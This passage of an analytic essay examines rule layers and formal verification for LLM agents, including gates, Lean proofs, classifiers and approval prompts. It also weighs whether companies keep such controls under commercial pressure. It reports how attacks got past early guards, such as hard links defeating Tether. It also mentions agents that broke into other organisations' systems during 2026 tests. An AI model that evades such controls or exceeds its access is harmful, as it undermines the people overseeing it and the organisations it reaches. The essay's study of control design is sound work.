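| Retrieve only what is needed | Block searches that ask for more than 50 results | The policy gives no number |
| Ask whether a duplicate entry is intended | Block every duplicate | The user can't approve one |
| Don't retry a failed change unless it clearly had no effect | Block every such retry | The exception is gone |
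| Check that the user has reviewed allergies before prescribing | Search the user's messages for words such as "reviewed" or "none" | The right words count as a review |

Other errors appear only when rules combine. One rule, based on the policy, blocks urgent orders unless the user asked for urgency. Another, transcribed from the server code, requires any stated priority to be "stat", the medical term for immediate. Together they block every order marked "routine", so an ordinary order gets through only if the agent leaves the priority blank. A search for contradictions wouldn't find this error, because some orders satisfy both rules.

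Mondl and colleagues tested the rules by replaying recorded runs. In tasks with no attack, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The researchers treat high block rates as evidence of coverage, but a single rule forbidding all changes would have blocked all 259. Two rules that require the user's confirmation each fired 416 times. A live agent might do much better because it could respond to a block by asking for confirmation, which a recorded agent can't do. The researchers didn't measure usefulness, although they warn that developers switch off protections that are too strict.

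### Code with conditions to prove

In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a policy as a Python function, along with conditions the function must satisfy. Suppose a company wants its agent to never email anyone outside the company. The model writes a function that takes a list of recipients and returns "allow" or "deny". It also writes a postcondition, for instance that if the function returns "allow", every address belongs to the company.

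Next, the model looks for ambiguities in the request and puts them to the user as questions. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible answers itself. It then writes tests and revises the function until they pass. Finally, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove

$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p\; \{C_{\text{post}}\},$$

which means that if the preconditions hold when the function $p$ starts, the postconditions hold when it finishes. If the proof fails, the model uses the error to revise the code or the conditions.

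Two of the paper's tests compare the functions' decisions with known answers, though it doesn't report what share of a written policy the functions capture. In the test on access to hospital databases, VeriGuard decided every case correctly with each of three models, while hand-coded rules were right 81.0% of the time. In the test on restrictions for web-browsing agents, VeriGuard was right in 95.1% to 97.2% of cases, compared with 77.5% for hand-coded rules, but between 5% and 9% of the actions it blocked should have been allowed. The hand-coded results come from a team that was presenting a rival guard, so a more careful programmer might have done better. Still, the comparisons are some evidence that a model can write access rules at least as well as people sometimes do.

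It is harder to tell what the proof adds. On a benchmark of attacks against agents, VeriGuard stopped every attack, but so did a language model that simply judged each action against the policy. Agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard than with the judging model (63.3% against 40.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash). When Miculicich and colleagues added the parts of their system one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification, so there were no successful attacks left for the proof to prevent.

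The proof also doesn't cover the step where a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the function's arguments while the agent runs. In an example from the instructions for VeriGuard's policy writer, a request to email two people gives one person's address but only the name of the other, Dona Jhonson. The example output includes an address for her at the company's domain that isn't in the request. If her real address is at another domain, a fully verified function still approves the email. The airline gates described earlier avoid this problem by reading the booking record directly.

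### Proofs that nobody has to trust a model for

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write proofs about rules for coding agents, which can run any command. Suppose a policy lets an agent upload a status report but not the company's confidential inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into it, and uploads it again. Both uploads use the same command, but the policy should allow only the first.

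Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records which files and network addresses the command accesses, and translates the record into abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". Every file has a confidentiality label, which also applies to any copy the agent makes of its contents. Tether makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows all the actions.

The labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. Let $T_n$ be the highest label among everything the agent has read after $n$ actions. If it then reads a file with label $\ell$,

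$$T_{n+1} = \max(T_n, \ell).$$

The policy allows a read only if $\ell$ is Sensitive or lower. So if $T_n$ is no higher than Sensitive, neither is $T_{n+1}$. The policy applies the same rule to data arriving over the network, and no other action raises $T$. An agent that starts without secret data therefore never reads anything labelled Secret, however many actions it takes. The full theorem also requires proving that copying can't remove the label from secret data.

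A language model writes such proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics and verified software. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step. Models make mistakes, but an invalid proof fails the check. If the property is false, the model can instead look for a sequence of actions that breaks it, and Lean checks that sequence too. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of a 24-rule policy this way.

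A model also helped write the policy. It proposed rules, the team tested them on benchmark recordings and checked the seven properties, and the model revised the rules until the properties held and the rules didn't block too much harmless work. For comparison, the paper cites about five years of community effort to develop practical policies for SELinux, a security system for the Linux operating system. The paper doesn't report how long the model-assisted process took.

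The policy stopped all 344 attacks in the recordings that Tether can model and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Claude Code's automatic reviewer, a language model that received the same policy as text, caught 89.2% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs. Sistla and colleagues had refined Tether's policy on benchmark recordings, which probably inflated its results. Tether also covers only part of each benchmark. They judged that detecting an attack would require understanding content, such as whether a permitted code change was malicious, for 28.2% of the recordings on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other.

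The proofs concern abstract actions, so their guarantees hold only if Lean's kernel is correct and other code correctly infers those actions from what a command did. When the team had another agent attack an early version, 40% of the attempts succeeded, partly because Tether missed hard links, which give one file several names. After two rounds of fixes, none succeeded.

### Plans written while the agent is running

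Tether's policy is finished before the agent starts work. *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) describes a BDI agent whose language model writes plans as requests arrive. The agent searches its library for a suitable plan and writes a new one if it finds none. After every few requests, the model reviews the library and keeps, revises or deletes plans according to how well they worked.

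One test question is how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run the distance to the Moon. The agent plans to look up his pace and the distance, divide, and round the result. After each step, a program checks a condition, such as "a value for `denominator` is known". About 90% of the conditions match simple patterns like this. In one run, the agent searched for the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace, but a check that `denominator` has a value would pass with either number. A second layer of checks can use the logic language Prolog, but the agent rarely uses it, and the model often writes Prolog that doesn't run.

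The agent answered 5 of 53 questions correctly in a single pass, and starting with 52 plans from an earlier run didn't raise the score. Lawton and colleagues mainly blame poor web searches and tool choices. The model, Qwen3-8B, is also small. The result is too weak to count against BDI agents in general, but it gives no evidence that machine-written plan libraries can compete.

Writing plans at run time also removes most of what made BDI agents attractive to verify. A model checker needs the plans in advance to establish that no run of the airline's agent cancels an ineligible booking. The guarantee that the agent eventually cancels an eligible booking is lost too, because the next plan may omit that step. Freezing the Utah agent's plan library wouldn't restore these guarantees, because its plans don't determine the agent's actions. Their steps are English sentences that a language model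 carries out using web search and a command line.

A gate on the booking system would still work. Another option is to verify each new plan before using it, as Soteria does, but that requires formal rules someone has already approved. The Utah team intends to add a policy layer and human approval but hasn't built either yet.

### A correct proof of the wrong rule

Go back to the Cedar rule for the airline. It lists the right four grounds, and a checker would find no contradictions or missing fields. But Cedar doesn't keep a history of events, so other code has to work out facts such as `bookedWithin24h`. Suppose the language model writes that code by comparing calendar dates:

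$$\text{bookedWithin24h}(R) \iff \text{date(now)} - \text{date(booked)} \le 1\ \text{day}.$$

If a model writes a rule that checks a 24-hour cancellation window by comparing dates, a customer who books at 00:05 on Monday can cancel at 23:55 on Tuesday, 47 hours and 50 minutes later. If the same model writes the postcondition, it may well compare dates again, and the proof will succeed. Checking all 32 possible records won't reveal the error either, because each record gives "booked within 24 hours" only as yes or no.

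This kind of mistake is realistic. In the hospital rules, the check against backdating compares only dates, so at 10:15 it accepts an entry timed 08:00 the same day. A stricter rule from the old server code blocks that entry, but it also blocks backdating that the user explicitly requested, which the policy allows.

No checker can prove that the specification matches what the airline meant without a formal statement of that meaning, which would itself need checking.

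One remedy is to give the model less to write. In *NOMOS*, people prepare a vocabulary of 34 conditions across three kinds of customer service, each with code to evaluate it. The compiler only connects clauses of the policy to these conditions and to tools. For "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", it selects the condition that the cabin is basic economy and the tool that changes flights. It then checks that both exist, that the tool supplies a reservation number, and that no other rule contradicts this one. If a person has defined the 24-hour condition correctly, the model can't get the subtraction wrong, although it can still attach the condition to the wrong tool. People also have to prepare the vocabulary for each new domain.

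### Who approves the specification?

An engineer can see that the code compares dates, but only someone with authority over refunds can say whether the airline meant 24 hours or the end of the next day. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that VeriGuard's proofs depend on the user manually confirming that the conditions express what the user wants. When no user is available, VeriGuard answers its own questions, and nobody with authority over the policy has approved the answers.

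A refunds manager may not be able to read Cedar or Lean, but can judge examples. Two models could translate the policy independently, and a solver could search for a booking on which the translations disagree. The manager would decide, for example, whether to allow a cancellation after 47 hours and 50 minutes. This method misses errors when both models misread the policy in the same way, so the manager should also see cases just inside and outside every limit.

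Reviewing one requirement at a time also helps. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a language model to turn the airline's policy into a checklist for each tool that changes a booking. The checklist separates requirements that a database look-up can confirm from those that depend on the conversation. A reviewer could use this division to find the requirements that code can't check.

Reading $n$ rules takes time roughly proportional to $n$, but $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of rules might interact. The 39 hospital rules form 741 pairs, and a single pair caused the trouble with routine orders. Nobody will review every pair by hand each time a rule changes.

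Tether's approach reduces this work. A person can approve seven general properties and let the prover establish that all 24 rules together satisfy them. When someone changes a rule, the model looks for new proofs, and the person is needed again only if the properties should change. Better models make this part easier. But someone still has to approve the labels and lists of permitted sites for each task, since a proof about secret files doesn't protect a file that nobody labelled secret.

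All seven of Tether's properties forbid something, so the approver should also state what must remain possible. For the hospital, one such property could be that a doctor can place an order marked "routine" for a confirmed patient. A checker would have found the two conflicting priority rules immediately.

### Is a machine-written rule still human knowledge?

Part of Sutton's objection doesn't apply to plans that a model writes, tests and revises, because people's time doesn't limit how many it can produce. Generating many candidates and discarding those that fail a check is also a form of search, one of the two methods he favours. He would probably still object that the model learned from human writing, but that applies to the open-ended agents these plans compete with too.

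The vocabulary is closer to what he warned about. People chose Tether's 11 abstract actions and the 34 conditions in *NOMOS*, and the rules can use nothing else. Like the hand-designed edge detectors in computer vision, these choices may leave out distinctions that turn out to matter. A model could extend the vocabulary, but someone would have to approve the new definitions, and the 24-hour example shows how easily a definition can be wrong.

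The 24-hour limit is a norm rather than human knowledge in Sutton's sense, whether a person or a language model writes the code. More computation can only help the airline state the limit precisely and work out its consequences.

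## Do companies keep, loosen or remove authored layers under commercial pressure?

A language model may make the airline's rules cheaper to write, but the airline still needs a reason to keep them. Rules turn away some customers who are in the right, and each new model makes fewer of the mistakes that rules are meant to prevent, so a company trying to cut costs might drop them.

By late 2025, companies with working agents had mostly kept their authored layers. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users, 14 in full production and 6 in pilots. They also surveyed 306 practitioners and analysed the 86 responses that concerned agents in production or pilot use. The study ran from April to November 2025.

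In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One of these agents helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It works through each task by itself. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated sandbox with rigorous automated checks on the agent's work.

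The survey results were similar. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Companies also restrict agents' permissions. One agent that investigates faults in live software can write a report for an engineer but can't change anything, and another has only the permissions of the employee using it.

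Practitioners' main concern was reliability. When asked for their top priority in developing agents, 38% chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. Much of this structure therefore encodes know-how for getting current models to work, and the bitter lesson implies that companies will remove it as models improve. Human review may last longer, because most of these jobs have no quick automatic test. Developers can run tests on a coding agent's changes, but a mistake by an agent handling insurance may go unnoticed until it has lost money or delayed a patient's approval.

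Better models don't always make the structure easier to remove. Some teams had tuned their prompts and tests so closely to one model that an upgrade broke the agent, and they kept the old model running beside the new one.

Pan and colleagues found many participants through their own professional networks, and they caution against treating these counts as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The teams were using models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, so the share of structured workflows may have fallen since. A workflow with a fixed sequence of steps also isn't necessarily verified. More of the surveyed teams checked their agents' work with people (74%) than with written rules (42%), and the study lists verifiable actions as a subject for future research.

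### Salesforce adds rules to its agents

Salesforce, a large vendor of customer-management software, has moved towards authored layers. Other companies build agents on its Agentforce platform, where a language model originally chose every step during the conversation. In October 2025, *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script* (Winkelmeyer, 2025) announced a language in which developers can write some of those steps as fixed logic. Salesforce dates the language's general release to February 2026, although LeMagIT's *TDX 2026* (2026) places it in April.

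Salesforce explains the change in a guide for software architects. Agents took different routes through the same workflow, so one that passed its tests could behave differently with real customers. Companies in regulated industries couldn't show that a particular transaction had followed a particular process. The old design also needed at least three calls to the language model for a simple exchange, and five or more for a task with several steps. Commercial pressure can favour an authored layer, because looking up an order with fixed code costs less than calling a model to select that step.

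The guide's main example is a bank transfer. Ordinary code sets a variable called `validation_passed` to true only after checking that the customer has named both accounts and a valid amount within the transfer limit. Until then, the platform leaves the transfer action off the list of tools it gives the model, so the model can't call it. Salesforce warns developers never to let the model set such a variable, since the check would then depend on the behaviour it is supposed to restrict.

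The example also shows how much the design still depends on the person writing the rules. If the amount is over the limit, the agent offers to split it into several transfers, which defeats the purpose if the bank wants to cap the total. Rules can also be skipped because of the order of execution. The guide tells developers to enforce business rules in a block of code that runs after the model has responded, but if a developer has marked an action's output for display, the platform leaves the loop early and never runs that block. A model checker could find this kind of error by examining the graph that the platform compiles from each script for a state machine to follow. Salesforce offers its customers a predictable route and an audit log, but not a proof.

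Around the end of 2025, the press described the same change as a loss of confidence in language models. The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on these models. It quoted Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes her as saying "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago", while Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* quotes her as saying that the company had "more trust in the LLM a year ago".

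Salesforce denies retreating. A spokesperson said the company was being more intentional about how it uses the models. Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan that Salesforce had said from the start that a language model alone isn't enough, and that 90% consistency isn't acceptable in finance or healthcare. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025) calls fixed logic a step forward for AI.

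Both accounts describe the same change to the product. Salesforce announced Agent Script before these stories appeared, so it wasn't responding to bad press. But Thattai's "from the start" is hard to reconcile with the company's guide, which says the earlier version left every decision to the model. Whatever executives felt about language models, they had learned from customers that the original design gave too little control.

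That demand is better documented than the executives' confidence. TechTarget's *Salesforce releases Agentforce dev tools, updates Agent Fabric* concludes from Agentforce's first year and a half that users want finer control over their agents. Rebecca Wettemann, an independent analyst, told TechTarget that customers had gone from a fear of missing out to a "fear of messing up". LeMagIT reported that about 23,000 companies had adopted Agentforce by early 2026, but Salesforce's executives said that only a little over 4,000 had an agent in production. Wettemann thinks Salesforce recognises that the rest won't put agents into production while they fear that the agents will overstep their limits.

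Salesforce is also selling more open-ended agents. In September 2026 it launched Hunter, a sales agent that can pursue a goal for weeks. *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a seller might ask it to rescue at-risk deals before the quarter ends. Hunter turns the request into a measurable goal, makes its own plan, and determines when it needs the seller's approval. It is still a pilot, and Rijo points out that the announcement doesn't explain how anyone sets the approval thresholds. The same launch included Marshall, a back-office agent that Salesforce promotes for its deterministic execution and its record of every action. So Salesforce is keeping fixed steps where customers need an audit trail and loosening them for sales work, where a seller can often repair a clumsy approach.

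### When does a gate pay for itself?

A company could sensibly remove a gate even if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose, using invented figures, that the airline's agent handles 100,000 requests a year. The gate wrongly blocks 500 acceptable actions, at $4 of a clerk's time each, or $2,000. It also prevents 10 wrongful cancellations that would have cost $600 each, or $6,000. The gate is worth a net $4,000 a year.

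But the $600 includes losses that fall on the passenger, such as a hotel room or a missed wedding. If the airline bears only a quarter of the losses, the gate saves it $1,500 a year but costs it $2,000. Removing the gate would save the airline $500 a year and cost its passengers $4,500.

A better model can also make the gate unprofitable. If the new model would wrongly cancel only 2 bookings, the gate prevents $1,200 in losses. The false blocks come from flaws in the gate's rule, so this example assumes that all 500 remain, at a cost of $2,000. Even an airline that paid for every loss would then save $800 by removing the gate. Repairing the gate might be better, because halving the false blocks would reduce their cost to $1,000 and make the gate worth keeping. Companies therefore have a good reason to audit a gate's rejections, as Reddy and colleagues did, before removing it.

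These calculations leave out disasters. Suppose that without the gate, one in every 10 million requests would lead to a disaster costing $2 million, such as an attacker persuading the agent to cancel thousands of ineligible bookings overnight. The airline should expect 0.01 such events a year, which adds $20,000 to the losses that the gate prevents in an average year.

| Situation | Losses prevented | Airline's share | Airline's saving | Cost of false blocks | Net value to the airline |
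|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | $6,000 | All | $6,000 | $2,000 | +$4,000 |
| Current model | $6,000 | A quarter | $1,500 | $2,000 | −$500 |
| Better model | $1,200 | All | $1,200 | $2,000 | −$800 |
| Better model, with rare disaster | $21,200 | All | $21,200 | $2,000 | +$19,200 |
| Better model, with rare disaster | $21,200 | A quarter | $5,300 | $2,000 | +$3,300 |

In general, the gate pays for the company if

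$$b\,(nL + qD) > fC,$$

where $b$ is the share of losses the company bears, $n$ the number of ordinary errors the gate prevents each year, $L$ the cost of each, $q$ the expected number of disasters it prevents each year, $D$ the cost of a disaster, $f$ the number of false blocks and $C$ the cost of each. With the better model and the rare disaster, the airline should keep the gate if it bears more than 2,000/21,200, or about 9%, of the losses.

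Nobody knows $q$. At 100,000 requests a year, a disaster that occurs once in 10 million requests would happen about once a century, so the airline's records will almost certainly never include one. If the true rate is ten times lower, the expected losses fall to $3,200 and the airline must bear more than 62% of them for the gate to pay for itself. A company may also have too little money to bear the full loss. If losing $100,000 would bankrupt it, it has no financial reason to count the other $1.9 million.

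False blocks, on the other hand, appear in the records every week as complaints and extra work for clerks. Pan and colleagues found a similar imbalance in why companies use agents. Among practitioners with deployed agents, 80% named higher productivity as a reason and only 12% named reducing risk. They explain that teams can measure productivity by timing a task, but measuring a reduction in risk takes much longer. A manager who counts only what is easy to measure will tend to undervalue a gate, even when the company bears every loss.

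### Braking at Uber and stop signs at Tesla

Companies have loosened safety rules, although the records don't always support a commercial explanation. In March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The software also waited one second before reacting to an emergency. According to the 2019 accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), it recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, so the delay left only 0.2 seconds to react.

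According to the NTSB, Uber added the one-second delay because it was concerned about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that wasn't there. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard, and the person behind the wheel could take over. The NTSB also reports that Uber switched off the Volvo system to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. Both are engineering reasons, and the first concerns false blocks, which matter because a car that brakes hard for nothing can cause a crash.

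Uber's change made sense only if an attentive operator was ready to brake. Nobody had made sure of that, and the operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on during tests.

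In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because a feature of its experimental Full Self-Driving software let them roll through some stop signs, in violation of traffic law. According to Tesla's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car could do this only if the driver had enabled the feature, the car approached an all-way stop at no more than 5.6 miles per hour, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The feature also required good visibility and a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less on every road entering the junction.

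The recall report states that failing to stop can increase the risk of a crash and that Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. It doesn't explain why Tesla introduced the feature. Tesla disabled it through a software update.

The rolling-stop exception was written as a set of conditions, so the regulator could object to it and Tesla could switch it off. A learned driver might pick up rolling stops by imitating people, without any such list. Engineers would then have to infer the habit from the car's behaviour and train it away. The relaxed lane rules of the simulated planner RAD are also explicit.

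The two cases show that companies have loosened authored safety rules on real roads, but neither record attributes the looser rule to commercial pressure.

### Users who stop reading the prompts

Users can loosen an authored layer too. Anthropic's Claude Code originally had a simple rule that it must ask before each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) drew on millions of interactions and found that experienced users increasingly let it run without approving anything by hand. Anthropic suggests that trust builds steadily, and that some of the change may come from users adjusting a strict default to their preferences as they get to know the product (text reproduced in The Greek Courier, 2026).

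According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to be moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That suits mistakes they can undo, but it doesn't protect against an action that does all its damage immediately.

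In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the rule for most individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier, a learned model that reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. In an October update, Anthropic said it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps.

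Anthropic's stated reason is that manual approval had become a habit. Users rejected only 3% of requests for individual actions but 39% of the plans Claude put to them, so they evidently looked harder at plans. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some commands automatically, and most of those rules permitted practically any command. Anthropic's other reason is that the agent can get more done by working longer without interruption. Among its business customers, users of the new mode submitted about 25% more code changes, although people who chose to adopt it may have been more productive anyway.

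Anthropic tested the two kinds of review on 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring.

| Dangerous commands | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
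| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier caught 937, or 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if something went wrong. Developers protecting their own work would probably do better, but they would have to catch far more commands to match the classifier.

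Evidence from real use is weaker but consistent with this. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of production-level severity, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users had chosen their own mode, and another language model graded the harm, so the difference may have other causes. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells both the agent and the classifier.

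This is a loss for rules that consist of asking a person every time. It doesn't show that a classifier would beat a fixed gate on an action that code can test, such as cancelling a booking. In the experiment, the classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands. A correct gate would let through no ineligible cancellations, but nobody can write such a gate for every possible shell command.

Anthropic also kept some of the fixed rules. Users' own permission rules still run before the classifier, except for very broad ones, which the new mode sets aside because they would let commands skip the check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

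The figures on bypassed prompts show a risk that the airline example left out. If a gate annoys employees so much that they find a way round it, it prevents no losses, although the company may still believe it does. The software company Gusto adopted the classifier because constant requests were pushing its engineers towards switching off permission checks entirely. An airline's clerks could likewise get round a badly designed gate, for instance by sharing a manager's override code. They would have much less reason to if the gate checked only cancellations and refunds and was usually right.

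### Liability, audits and regulation

In the airline example, much depends on $b$, the share of the losses that the company bears, which the law can change. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after he had travelled. The airline refused to honour this and in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

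With the current model and no disasters, the hypothetical gate pays for itself once the airline bears more than a third of the losses. Rulings like *Moffatt* raise that share, but few customers will go to a tribunal over several hundred dollars, so an airline may still avoid most of the cost. Liability is a stronger reason to keep safeguards where one mistake can injure someone or wipe out a large account, because the victim then has good reason to sue.

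The European Union is widening manufacturers' liability through its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. This matters to a carmaker choosing between planners, but a passenger whose only loss is the price of another ticket couldn't claim under it.

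Audits give companies a different reason to keep authored layers. Salesforce warns in its guide that "the agent decided" won't satisfy a compliance review. An open-ended agent can also log what it did, but if an auditor asks why a loan was refused, a written rule and the values it tested make a better answer than a language model's account of its own reasoning. The company needs such rules only for decisions subject to review.

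The EU's AI Act will require companies that supply high-risk systems to build in automatic logging and effective human oversight. High-risk uses include software that evaluates job candidates, so they probably include some of the recruitment company Adecco's work with Agentforce, where agents qualify candidates. The airline's booking assistant probably isn't high-risk. The Act doesn't require hand-written rules, though a fixed workflow is one of the easier ways to show an inspector what the system does and where a person can intervene.

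These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has moved them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay weakens the incentive for any company that was adding controls only to meet the deadline. A company designing a system it expects to use for five years has less reason to change its plans, because adding a fixed decision point later may mean rebuilding the agent around it.

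Companies also restrict agents without waiting for a court or a regulator. After agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work and tightened their controls. The rare event had already happened, so they did not need to estimate $q$ before acting. However, the companies chose these restrictions themselves and can also lift them.
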